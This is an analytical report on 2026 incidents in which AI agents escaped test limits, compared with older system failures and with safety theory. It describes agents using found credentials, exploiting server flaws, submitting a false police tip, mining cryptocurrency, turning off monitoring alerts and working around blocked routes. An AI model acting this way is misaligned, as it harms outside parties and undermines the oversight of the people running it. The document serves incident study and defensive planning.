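On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which agents searching US government websites had gone beyond their instructions. In one, agents collected public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted some of it on another site. In another, agents used keys they had found to obtain public data.

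Reports disagree about where the second case happened. The Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), places it at the Department of Education. Other coverage reports that OpenAI described agents using publicly available credentials at the Census Bureau, and Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* names the Commerce Department, which the bureau belongs to. The Census Bureau is therefore more likely. Transluce, a research group that evaluates AI systems, separately claimed that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. OpenAI has not confirmed this, and the department found no evidence of any effect on its website or databases.

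Hours after the disclosure, OpenAI paused training of its latest models. The Los Angeles Times calls it the company's second halt in three months; the first came in July, after the Hugging Face attack was disclosed. Reports of agents acting on their own were mounting, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had both called for a slowdown.

OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again in future. It gave no date for resuming, and only OpenAI can judge whether it has met that condition.

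Some agents may have kept internet access after the pause. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI now monitored models in real time during tests, with an alarm for any unintended contact with the internet. He credited this with letting the company tell the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. That warning went out the week after OpenAI announced its pause. If the hack also happened after the announcement, some agents still had live access, possibly because they ran on models the pause did not cover. The alarm seems to have shortened the delay without preventing the hack.

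### More than 100 notifications

By 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). No higher figure emerged at Kwon's hearing ten days later. OpenAI's phrase is broad enough to cover both the Medicare breach and an unwanted post on a public page, and one organisation may have suffered several incidents, so the figure is not a count of break-ins.

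The total will probably grow, because OpenAI is still searching about 50 petabytes of data going back to November 2025 and expects the work to take months. Its models do much of the searching, on around 7,000 dedicated processors, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day.

In the blog post announcing the figure, OpenAI conceded that some models had gone online in ways it had not planned, and that some had lacked "the ideal restrictions". CNA's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* quotes the sentence. The phrase is a mild description of missing limits, but it places part of the fault with the people who configured the runs.

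### The tip to Philadelphia police

In July 2026 Anthropic was using Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its cheaper models, to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carry them out. Anthropic's instructions ruled out purchases, logins, new accounts, destructive submissions and the entry of personal data, but they did not prohibit the model from submitting forms.

One of the random pages described an unsolved homicide and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July the model submitted a tip. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* gives the text, in which the supposed witness recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. The page did not describe a suspect. The model left the optional name and contact fields blank.

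Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Anthropic read the transcript and believes the model was producing example content, not trying to deceive anyone, though the company says further analysis may change its view. The task makes this explanation plausible, because a model that has to make up a use for a tip form and then perform it will almost inevitably write a false tip. The designers seem to have made a mistake in Reason's sense, by planning a task that was harmless on most pages and letting chance decide which pages the model would visit. They had also listed forbidden actions, without thinking of forms, where an allowlist would have been safer.

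The police website marked the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. The department has not explained why the site marked it as spam. The department learned of the incident only when Anthropic contacted it, and then found the submission in the site's records, according to KSAT's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026).

Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, after 72 days, and shut down the automated process that had produced it. The company notified the police on 7 October, met them the next day and published its own account on 9 October. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) quotes the police department calling a two-month delay "unacceptable".

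Anthropic had been searching its transcripts since July, so a lack of records does not explain the delay. The monitors it described on 31 August covered recent internal evaluations of unreleased models and were designed to detect sandbox escapes and misconfigurations. They found misconfigurations that models had used, but none had led to a compromise of outside systems. Haiku 4.5 had already been released, and its task was to visit live websites, so it did not need to escape a sandbox. The search of 481 million transcripts that Anthropic reported on 9 September was much wider, but it was meant to find incidents comparable to the break-ins, and a reviewer looking for those could easily miss a short message in a web form.

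At the Australian hearing on 6 October, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found nothing like OpenAI's breaches of Australian government websites. His statement concerned Australia only. By then Anthropic had known about the Philadelphia tip for eight days, and the police heard about it the day after the hearing.

### Other forms, fees and a researcher's query

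The false tip to police was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In another evaluation, Anthropic told Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final submission of a form, but the model submitted several forms because it expected one more confirmation page. An unreleased research model was supposed to practise on a copy of a government form, but it submitted the real one after the copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, citing Bloomberg, adds that Anthropic's agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications through the US State Department's website, and that nobody processed them.

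Given these errors, a rule against submitting forms would probably not have been enough in Philadelphia. The models that submitted forms by accident had been told where to stop or given a practice copy, but the submit button on the live website still worked.

Other models got around obstacles to finish a task. Claude Mythos Preview hit an error in a university's public analysis tool, used a basic software flaw to run commands on the university's server and completed its calculation there. Mythos 5, trying to work out where a photograph had been taken, used access tokens from a local government's property map to query the map's server directly. It did something similar while an Anthropic researcher was using it for ordinary work, and obtained a state agency's data without paying the usual fee. Because the researcher was not testing the model, the precautions an operator takes before an evaluation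 would not have applied.

Anthropic calls most of this behavior "persistence," meaning that the model works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. It considers these cases much less severe than its hacking incidents, with minimal effect on the world. The Philadelphia police replied that their safeguards had limited the impact of the tip but did not make it less serious for an AI system to pose as someone with knowledge of a homicide. The police have the better argument on this point, because the outcome depended on a spam filter that Anthropic did not control.

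The company has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It has dropped some public tests, moved others to offline versions and restricted the tool its models use to fetch web pages. Cutting off access would have prevented the tip whatever the prompt said. The restricted fetch tool matters more when a researcher needs the live web for ordinary work, which the cutoff does not cover.

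### A firewall alert at Alibaba

In an earlier case at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations early one morning. They came from the servers on which a team was training ROME, a model built to work as an agent. Some of the traffic was probing the internal network, and some resembled cryptocurrency mining. *Let It Flow* (2025), the paper that introduced ROME, says the team first treated the violations as a conventional security incident and suspected a misconfigured outbound rule or an intruder.

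The violations recurred at irregular intervals over several runs. The team compared the firewall alert times with its training records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes when the agent was using tools and running code. The model's logs showed it making the calls that produced the traffic. In one episode, the agent had opened a remote-access connection from an Alibaba machine to an outside address. It had also diverted processors from training and used them to mine cryptocurrency. Neither action was requested in a prompt or needed for the tasks.

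The match between two separate sets of records is good evidence that the agent, not an intruder, caused the traffic. It is weaker evidence for the team's explanation that the behaviour arose spontaneously from reinforcement learning, because something the agent read during a task might have prompted it. The paper's account of the incident does not give the date of the first alert or the number of runs, so the time from the first violation to the correct diagnosis is unknown. It does not mention any outside victim or notification.

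The team's first guess was partly right, because an allowlist of outgoing destinations would have blocked the connection whoever opened it. The paper's remedy was instead to write tasks with hidden security temptations and train ROME on examples of handling them safely. This may make such actions rarer, but an operator would still need the allowlist when the training fails.

### Where the time went

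The known dates show how much of each delay came before the operator found the problem and how much came after.

| Case | Event | Operator found it | Affected party learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 2025 or earlier | Firewall alert, cause identified later | No outside victim named |
| DSEWiki | From May 2026 | Weeks before disclosure on 5 September | Administrator saw the posts as they arrived |
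| Medicare | 18 June | August | 10 September, after 84 days |
| US government sites | Summer | By 25 September | By late September |
| Philadelphia tip | 18 July | 28 September, after 72 days | 7 October, after 81 days |
| New South Wales government | Date not reported | Real-time alarm | Within 48 hours |

Most of the delay in Philadelphia, and probably in the Medicare case, happened because nobody had reviewed the records. Both companies kept logs of what their agents did, but found the incidents only after the Hugging Face attack gave them a reason to look. Transcripts are easy to store, but reading 50 petabytes of them occupies thousands of processors for months. Reviewing each day's runs as they finish is a much smaller job, and it lets the operator warn an outsider while the outsider's own records are still fresh.

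Alibaba's firewall could flag mining traffic because training servers should not produce any. But an agent that browses the web may visit a police website or a health portal as part of its normal work, so a monitor has to examine what the agent does on the page.

Someone also has to be responsible for working out what an alert means. At Alibaba, the team needed both the firewall's record of the traffic and the training records of the agent's actions to find the cause. At OpenAI, nobody seems to have connected the May sightings with the June alert. A similar problem arose outside the company when OpenAI sent its Medicare warning to a general inbox, where no particular official was expecting it.

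The people affected could do little to shorten the delay. Services Australia apparently saw nothing. The Philadelphia police had the tip in their records, but a false tip from a model looks like one from anyone else. DSEWiki's administrator saw thousands of strange posts and could delete them, but the posts alone would not have identified the company whose training run produced them. A group of researchers working from the wiki's edit history eventually published the connection.

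An operator that finds such an incident may be the only party that knows both what happened and who was responsible. It also has reasons to delay reporting it, since the facts are incomplete and the news is embarrassing. Anthropic took nine days to tell the Philadelphia police about a single web form, although it had the transcript and the name of the website. Australia is considering making such reports compulsory, and OpenAI told the inquiry that it would welcome the rule.

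## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares fifteen failures. It leaves out NORAD's false alarms of June 1980, which came from a broken chip, and incidents with too little public detail, such as those at Google and Meta. The delay is the time the operator took to recognise the failure, unless the entry gives a different measure. Knight Capital's router and CrowdStrike's sensor already ran on live systems and did not have to escape containment, so their entries read "faulty release".

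| Case | Assumed boundary | Actual condition | Way out | Who noticed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NORAD, 1979 | Test data would stay off the warning displays | Engineers tested on the live system | Open path | Officers comparing sensors | Minutes |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | All eight servers had the new code | One still had the old code | Faulty release | Senior staff | At once, but 45 minutes of trading |
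| Hawaii, 2018 | Staff would treat the call as a drill | The drill used the live alert software | Open path | Agency staff | At once, but 38 minutes to correct |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | The validator would reject a bad file | The validator relied on a wrong definition | Faulty release | Customers, whose machines crashed | 78 minutes to withdraw the file |
| Replit, 2025 | A written freeze protected the data | The agent could change the live database | Open path | The user | About a day at most |
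| Amazon, 2025 (disputed) | The agent's role had narrow permissions | The role had broad ones | Open path | Not public | Not public |
| ROME at Alibaba, 2025 or earlier | Not stated | Training servers could connect to outside addresses | Open path | A firewall | Not public |
| PocketOS, 2026 | The token only managed web addresses | The token could delete data | Open path | The founder | Under 30 hours |
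| Irregular and Anthropic, 2026 | The tests had no internet access | The network was connected | Open path | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | Up to seven months |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026 | Agents could only install packages | The package service had flaws that led outside | Software flaw | Hugging Face, though OpenAI staff saw earlier signs | Nine days to link the attack to OpenAI's agents |
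| DSEWiki, 2026 | Agents could only read the web | Agents could post on it | Open path | The wiki's administrator | Not public |
| Medicare, 2026 | The agent would stay on public pages | Nothing kept it there | Open on purpose | OpenAI, reviewing records | At least six weeks |
| AISI, 2026 | Agents would attack only the practice network | Agents could contact anyone | Open on purpose | AISI's monitoring | Three days |
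| Philadelphia, 2026 | A list of banned actions covered the risks | The list left out web forms | Open on purpose | Anthropic | 72 days |
| Trajectory Labs, 2026 | The model's own safeguards would hold | Agents could probe a live website | Open on purpose | Epoch AI | By the next morning |

How quickly operators noticed depended largely on where the damage appeared. Knight lost its money, PocketOS lost its data, and Hawaii's staff received the false alert on their own phones. In the three slowest cases (Irregular, Medicare and Philadelphia), AI agents affected outsiders while the operator's systems kept working. A fault in older software can go unnoticed for years, as the one in Knight's router did from 2005 to 2012, but Knight's fault did no harm until the morning everyone saw it. Anthropic's models had broken into other companies' systems months before anyone looked.

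All fifteen cases are known failures, so they cannot show how common the same weaknesses are among operators who had no incident. After the first disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two in nine days did not establish an industry pattern, though more have followed. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. But nobody has counted the tests that had the same weaknesses and caused no harm.

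### Four candidate patterns

**Isolation that nobody checked.** In several cases, people believed that an agent could not do something, and apparently nobody tested whether it could. Irregular's tests fit this pattern best. It also fits Replit, PocketOS, the German wiki and, by the company's own account, Amazon. Knight fits if the pattern includes any unverified condition, since nobody inspected the eighth server. The paper on ROME does not explain what its team had believed about the network.

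The other eight cases are exceptions. NORAD's engineers and Hawaii's officers knew they were using live equipment. CrowdStrike checked its file, but against a wrong definition. OpenAI's network rules blocked an agent that tried to connect directly, but its agents got out through a service that OpenAI had deliberately allowed. In the Medicare, AISI, Philadelphia and Trajectory Labs cases, the operators had put their agents online on purpose.

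A check at the start can also go out of date during a run. In *When the sandbox won't hold*, Ramesh (2026) reports that Daniel Alabi, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, thinks OpenAI relied on a single assessment made when the test began. Alabi argues that a long task can create new risks along the way, so each new capability should prompt a new decision about whether to continue. OpenAI's later timeline supports this argument, because its agents acquired a message board and other people's credentials after their runs had started.

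Several cases relied on instructions instead of enforced limits. Lemkin's code freeze, the rules in PocketOS's coding tool and Anthropic's list of banned web actions were all instructions to an AI system. In two older cases, the instructions were for people. NORAD relied on operating procedures to keep test data away from the displays, and Hawaii relied on staff hearing the word "exercise". At Amazon, the normal rule requiring two approvals apparently did not restrict what the agent's role could do.

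Irregular's and AISI's tests are unexpected exceptions because the operators left out instructions that were needed. Trajectory Labs relied on the model's training and told its agents never to stop. OpenAI's hacking test had both instructions and technical limits. OpenAI has not published the prompts in the Medicare and wiki cases. Instructions played no part at Knight, at CrowdStrike or in ROME's mining.

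In thirteen of the fifteen cases, as far as the accounts show, the operator had no working technical control between the system and the harmful action. The other two were CrowdStrike, which had a validator that failed, and OpenAI, which had a boundary that its agents had to break.

**In five cases, warnings reached the wrong people.** OpenAI's case is the clearest, since one team knew in May that agents had got online and another learned in June that they were cooperating. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in monitoring and governance. Alibaba's firewall alerts made no sense without the training records. The wiki's administrator and Epoch AI watched agents misbehave but could not switch them off, and Lemkin saw his agent ignore a freeze that Replit gave him no way to enforce.

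Knight's staff received warnings but did not read them. In Hawaii, managers knew that the officer had confused drills with real events before, and they had the authority to act. NORAD's officers and AISI's staff both understood what they were seeing and had the power to respond. The published accounts of Irregular, Medicare, Philadelphia, PocketOS and CrowdStrike mention no early warning that anyone saw, and too little is known about Amazon to say whether there was one.

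People with the authority to fix a problem can still misjudge the evidence. Anthropic found that its human reviewers, who could have removed flawed training tasks, had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about them as false positives, which left the tasks in use for longer.

**Several cases split responsibility between teams or firms.** In three of them, two companies divided responsibility for a boundary: Irregular and Anthropic, Replit and SaaStr, and Railway and PocketOS. In the OpenAI, Alibaba and Hawaii cases, responsibility was divided among teams or shifts. The NORAD case fits only partly, because GAO blamed NORAD's many contractors for delays, not for the false alert.

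In the remaining eight cases, one organisation seems to have controlled all the relevant parts of the setup. For example, AISI wrote its own prompt and ran its own network, and Anthropic designed the task that produced the false police tip. Splitting responsibility for containment between organisations makes some errors harder to find, because each may be doing what it thinks the other expects. But putting one organisation in charge would not have prevented most of these failures.

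### What agents add to older software failures

When an agent meets an obstacle, it often looks for another way to do its job. When OpenAI's network rules stopped one agent from connecting directly, it went through the package service, and Trajectory Labs' agents found new routes after the company blocked the old ones. Power Peg and CrowdStrike's sensor did not look for alternatives. Power Peg kept sending the same kind of order, and the sensor crashed whenever it read the missing value.

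Models also try to cross sandbox boundaries outside hacking tests. Anthropic gave its models simulated jobs in software engineering, data engineering and system administration that they could not complete without probing or crossing a sandbox boundary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross it in 70 percent of runs, Mythos 5 in about 60 percent, Opus 5 in 15 percent and Mythos 5.1 in none. An automated tester wrote the scenarios, so the exact rates may not carry over to real work, but the spread is wide enough to matter when choosing a model. An agent that tries to cross boundaries may also respond to a partial repair by looking for another route, so an operator cannot assume that closing one route will contain it.

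Agents also act on what they infer about their situation. The PocketOS agent guessed that its deletion would affect only the staging copy, and OpenAI's agents treated a checker as active when nobody had switched it on. In this respect, agents resemble the officer at Hawaii's alert terminal more than Knight's router. A false sentence in a prompt can therefore cause damage by itself, unlike a wrong comment in an ordinary program.

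More evidence does not always correct the inference that an environment is simulated. Anthropic paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after deciding to publish the malicious package, the model said they might in about 88 percent of answers. By the time it published the package, more than a thousand actions later, that rate was near zero, even though the model had seen more signs that the internet was real. In five places it responded to such signs by noting that its next step would work whether the internet was real or simulated, though none of those steps was itself harmful.

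Finally, operators run the same test many times. If an agent misbehaves with probability *p* in one run, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one incident in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At the rate in Anthropic's first search, about one run in 23,500, the chance of an incident would be 35 percent in 10,000 runs and 99 percent in 100,000. On a network known to be open, the chance could be much higher.

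The formula also assumes that one run cannot affect another, which was not true at OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents reached milestones none could have reached alone, often because some of them tried experiments that risked failing their own task and shared the results. CrowdStrike's file also did its damage through repetition, but it made millions of machines fail in the same way. Agents vary their attempts, so repeated runs amount to a search for whatever works.

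### The dispute over cause

Some critics blame the people who set up the tests. Oli Buckley, a professor of cybersecurity at Loughborough University, told Live Science that OpenAI's staff had measured success by whether the model reached an objective, relaxed the usual controls and underestimated how well it would find an unexpected route. WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* reports that other experts, including the social scientist Hannes Cools of the University of Amsterdam, think OpenAI was wrong to blame the technology. Anthropic took a similar view of its own incidents in its first account of them, as did Irregular's chief executive.

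The opposing argument is based on cases where models recognised the boundary and carried on. Anthropic reported that in all four Opus 4.7 runs, the model eventually recognised that it was attacking a real system but did not stop. OpenAI's agents often acknowledged that the attack on Hugging Face was outside their task, and OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers expect that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

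It helps to ask in each case whether a correct setting would have prevented the harm, and whether a better-behaved model would have prevented it under the same wrong setting.

A different setting would have prevented the failure in all four cases without AI agents, if "setting" includes separate equipment at NORAD and a matching definition at CrowdStrike. In most of the eleven agent cases, either a different setting or different behavior by the agent would have been enough. PocketOS's database would have survived if the token had been unable to delete data or if the agent had asked before deleting. Anthropic's models would have been kept away from strangers if the network had been closed or if the models had stopped when they saw a real company.

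Three cases are exceptions. OpenAI could not have prevented the Hugging Face attack by correcting one wrong setting, because its agents exploited unknown flaws. OpenAI would have had to remove the package service or stop the test. The Medicare agent needed the web for its task, so its operator could have restricted its web access but not removed it. In Philadelphia, a block on forms would certainly have worked, but a better model might still have invented a use for the page and carried it out, because the task seemed to ask for that.

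The two answers rest on different kinds of evidence. The claim that a model cannot attack a website it cannot reach needs little proof, but whether another model would have behaved better is an empirical question. Anthropic tested this by having different models take over three of the transcripts just before a harmful step. The table gives the share of replays in which each model did not proceed on its next turn.

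| Model | Mythos 5, about to commit to publishing the package | Research model, about to approach other machines | Opus 4.7, on finding the real business |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model in the original run | 23% | Near 0% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | Near 0% | Nearly 50% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | About 85% | About 75% | About 82% |

A different model would often have helped, but Opus 5 was perfect in one situation and no better than the original model in another. These replays also cover only a single turn. If a long run involved five such decisions, all independent, a model that holds back 85 percent of the time would hold back all five times in only about 44 percent of runs. A closed network's protection doesn't depend on the model deciding correctly each time, but it covers only the routes its designers thought of.

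When both answers are yes, either change alone would have prevented the incident. The test therefore cannot show how to divide the blame, but it does show why the incidents required two failures. Anthropic admits that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment. Without that layer, only the model's own conduct could have prevented the incidents.

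Training also matters to the dispute, because a company that blames its model is partly blaming the staff who trained it. Developers shape a model's conduct through training, and training has configuration errors too. In spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than it could vet them. It froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of the tasks in use for problems such as rewards that a model could earn by cheating. When Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 to cheat in this way, that version attacked a simulated Hugging Face in 38 percent of runs, while none of the production models Anthropic tested did so. However, the simulation was simplified, and Anthropic found no single root cause for Mythos 5's behaviour.

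The distinction matters more in practice for customers. PocketOS and SaaStr did not train the models they used and could not have made the models themselves safer. Their only option was to limit the models' access, which their suppliers made difficult or impossible.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) borrows from aviation accident investigation and describes a chain of three kinds of cause, rather than choosing between operator and model. System factors are choices in training and design, contextual factors are the agent's task, tools and information, and cognitive errors are failures in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. The cognitive error comes last, and the other factors help produce it. In the Mythos 5 incident, the model's dismissal of genuine certificates would be the cognitive error, the open network and false prompt would be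 contextual factors, and the lack of training tasks that rewarded accepting an obstacle would be a system factor.

The chain is a better description than either side's slogan. But its categories concern the agent and its surroundings, so they do not obviously cover the on-call staff who let OpenAI's run continue on 27 June. The aviation method that Ezell and colleagues cite covers such staff through its separate levels for supervision and the organisation.

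### Normal accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow developed the best-known theory of why complex systems fail, based on two properties. A system has complex interactions when its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot easily see. It is tightly coupled when one event quickly leads to the next, leaving little room to intervene. Perrow argued that in a system with both properties, several small failures will eventually combine into an accident that nobody could have foreseen. He called such accidents normal because they follow from the system's structure, not because they are frequent.

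OpenAI's case fits this well. Its agents shared a credential and a package service, some had impossible tasks, and many feared a checker that did not exist. None of these facts looks disastrous alone. OpenAI describes "a rare and unexpected confluence of events" and warns that security gaps often come from several seemingly unrelated changes. Perrow also argued that safety devices add complexity and can cause accidents of their own. OpenAI had installed the package service partly to reduce outside traffic, but the agents got out through it. Knight's case fits too. Its loss required an abandoned function, a relocated counter, a reused flag and a missed server, and orders then went out faster than staff could reason about them.

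Perrow's theory explains much less about an exercise left online or a token with too many permissions. He thought system accidents were far less common than ordinary failures of one component, and most of the fifteen cases are closer to the ordinary kind. Many were also loosely coupled. Anthropic's runs, for example, went on for hours with nobody watching.

### The high-reliability reply

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and others at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, that run dangerous systems with few serious accidents. They found overlapping checks, constant training and close attention to small errors. In an emergency, authority shifted to whoever knew most. Even a junior sailor on a carrier's deck could halt flight operations without asking a superior. The researchers concluded that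 good organisation can offset much of the danger that Perrow attributed to a system's structure.

AISI's staff did this when they stopped every run soon after the 28 July alert, and NORAD's officers did it when they compared the display with the sensors. OpenAI's responders also investigated their 27 June alert but let the run continue.

High-reliability theory is harder to apply to new systems. An aircraft carrier's crew can learn from thousands of similar launches, but developers test a new model because they do not know what it can do. Joshua Saxe, a security researcher who previously worked at Meta, told Scientific American that OpenAI's testing was "totally normal" and that the industry had done it for years, but in his view the models had become more capable. If he is right, years without a serious accident gave operators confidence in a practice that was becoming more dangerous each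 time they repeated it. AISI made a similar error when it relied on a judgement about internet access that it had made for earlier models.

Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) by studying American nuclear weapons operations, including false warnings at NORAD. He found more support for Perrow, partly because organisations have reasons to hide or reinterpret their near misses. But both theories are hard to refute, because a long record without accidents might reflect good organisation or might only mean that a rare combination of failures has not yet occurred.

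### "Human error" as a label

Someone can accept either theory and still treat "human error" as the cause of a failure. In *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error*, the safety researcher Sidney Dekker argues that "human error" is a judgement people make after they know the outcome, and that the label only marks where an investigation stopped. He says investigators should instead ask why the action made sense to the person at the time, given what that person knew and was trying to achieve.

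This makes Knight's removal of the new code easier to understand. Irregular attributed its own incidents to human error and time pressure, which is the kind of label Dekker objects to. The same objection can apply to models. Calling an agent "rogue" or "misaligned" doesn't explain its behaviour unless someone also tests, as Anthropic did, what made that behaviour more or less likely.

Dekker is also wary of counterfactuals, because a sentence about what staff could have done describes an event that never happened. This objection fairly applies to the two questions about settings and models. Answering them shows which barriers would have mattered, but not why people left them out.

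His approach has weaknesses. Some criticisms do not depend on hindsight, because OpenAI missed a warning in May and security engineers had recommended denying access by default since 1975. Understanding why a decision seemed reasonable does not settle what an operator owes to an outsider whose server its agent entered. The method also needs evidence about what people saw and thought, which companies rarely publish. OpenAI's timeline records what its responders found after the alert of 27 June, but not why on-call staff thought the run did not have to stop.

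## Checking, monitoring, stopping and investigating

Staff can act on an alert faster if someone has already decided who may stop a run and on what evidence. NIST, NSA and CISA cover this in the ten voluntary practices they published on 16 October 2026. The practices are for agents that developers already train and test, although the title refers to "super intelligence", the agencies' term for AI. They fall into five stages, and the last column of the table applies each stage to a single test run.

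| Stage | Practices | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Readiness of staff | Tests that outbound connections fail and names who may stop the run |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring; 4. Validating and securing the monitors | Triggers a test alert and confirms that someone receives it |
| Respond | 5. Keeping evidence; 6. Shutting down | Stops the run and saves the records |
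| Recover | 7. Verifying containment before resuming | Repeats every check on the rebuilt system |
| Report | 8. Affected parties; 9. Government; 10. The public | Warns the owner of any system the agent reached |

### Before the run

The agencies ask operators to design controls assuming that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations. An operator who does this will test the network instead of relying on a diagram or a contractor's assurances.

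To check that a sandbox is cut off from the internet, a tester tries to reach an outside address from inside it, and the attempt should fail. The tester should also try the same address from a machine that is supposed to be online, because a request also fails when the outside site is down. The test has to cover every machine the agent can use, including the practice targets, which gave two of Anthropic's models their route to the internet. It also has to cover connections other than web pages, such as DNS, the service that looks up internet addresses. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in September an OpenAI model got online through a misconfigured DNS service.

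Whoever wrote the prompt then needs to see the results and correct any statement that does not match them.

Other preparations limit what an agent could do if the network check missed something. The agencies recommend using each machine for only one run, stating the scope of the task in the instructions, and giving the agent access only to what the task needs. They also want a structured risk assessment before a run starts. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that one assessment can cover several runs. That saves work, but AISI's judgement about internet access shows how an assessment can go out of date as models improve.

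The agencies want runs to start or resume only when senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, adds that the guidance calls for executives to be more personally involved in pausing projects. A restart can wait for an executive, but in an emergency the engineer on call should be able to stop a run alone and explain the decision afterwards.

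In a 2026 survey of 600 senior security staff, 73 percent said they would not be fully ready to carry out their incident plan if a major cyberattack came the next day, although 99 percent of organisations had a plan. TechTarget's *The incident response mistake 73% of leaders make* reports that they most lacked decision authority agreed in advance and rehearsed ways to escalate a problem. Sygnia, which ran the survey, sells incident response services, and its questions concerned attacks on companies. But some respondents felt that executives, lawyers and communications staff slowed them down in a crisis, and this could just as easily happen when an AI agent has escaped.

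Saul (2026), who runs an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises deciding beforehand what staff can isolate without breaking a live service, and what the consequences of doing nothing would be. For an evaluation, deciding what to isolate is usually easy because no customer depends on the run, so stopping it mainly loses time.

Staff can also rehearse responding to incidents. O'Reilly's *Practicing Incident Response Readiness (Preparedness)* describes a Google exercise, the Wheel of Misfortune, in which teams re-create their own past incidents. OpenAI could re-create its 27 June alert, giving on-call staff only what the responders knew that day, to see whether they stop the run.

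### How one error can disable three layers

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes using several layers of protection so that if one fails, others can prevent the harm, limit it or alert staff. A calculation with invented probabilities shows that how much the extra layers help depends on whether they fail independently.

Suppose a closed network, a monitor and an automatic stop protect outsiders from an agent, and each fails in 1 run in 100. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail in the same run is

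0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001, or one in a million.

Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs. In a series that long, the expected number of runs in which all three layers fail is 0.14, or about one such run for every seven series of that length.

Now suppose that one configuration file controls all three layers, and that in 1 run in 1,000 someone loads the wrong file. That error disables all three layers at once and raises the expected number of unprotected runs to about 141. If each layer became ten times more reliable, the expected number from independent failures would fall from 0.14 to 0.00014, but the total would stay at about 141. Adding a fourth layer controlled by the same file would not reduce it either.

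The figure of 141 is based on each error affecting only one run, but a wrong setting usually stays wrong until someone corrects it. If a single such error appeared halfway through the series and nobody noticed, the remaining 70,503 runs would all be unprotected, 500 times the earlier figure. A rare error can therefore expose more runs than a frequent one if it lasts long enough.

An unprotected run does no harm unless the agent uses the opening. If 1 agent in 1,000 did, 141 unprotected runs would carry about a 13 percent chance of at least one incident, and 70,503 would probably produce about 70. The real number could be higher, because agents that exchange notes, as OpenAI's did, can tell one another about an opening that hasn't been closed.

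A check before every batch of 1,000 runs would leave at most 1,000 runs exposed, provided it actually tests the setting. Repeating the check will not help if it relies on the same wrong assumption as the configuration, as CrowdStrike's validator did.

### Monitors

In every case known by early August 2026, operators took at least several days to detect the unwanted behaviour, according to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*. The agencies recommend monitoring the model, the harness, the host machine and the network, and doing some of this monitoring in real time.

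When a monitor sends no alerts, there may be nothing to report, or the monitor may have stopped working. To find out which, an operator can run a harmless script that requests a blocked address and time how long the alert takes to reach the person on call. The test is worth repeating during a long run, because a monitor can stop working partway through. Ghaffary (2026) reports in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* that OpenAI's agents weakened and turned off alerts for an internal monitoring system while working on two coding tasks.

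The agencies therefore want monitors and logs kept out of the agents' reach. The Vanguard USA reports that the agencies also want shutdown policies to cover cases where a monitor fails or someone tampers with it. By November, OpenAI had a similar safeguard in a system called Control Room, which stops research models' output on command. If Control Room becomes unavailable, OpenAI's most capable research models also stop, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

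Operators can also place decoys where an agent would find them only by exceeding its limits. The agencies call these canaries, but they are unrelated to software companies' canary releases. An alert from a well-placed decoy is unlikely to be false, because an agent doing its task has no reason to touch the decoy.

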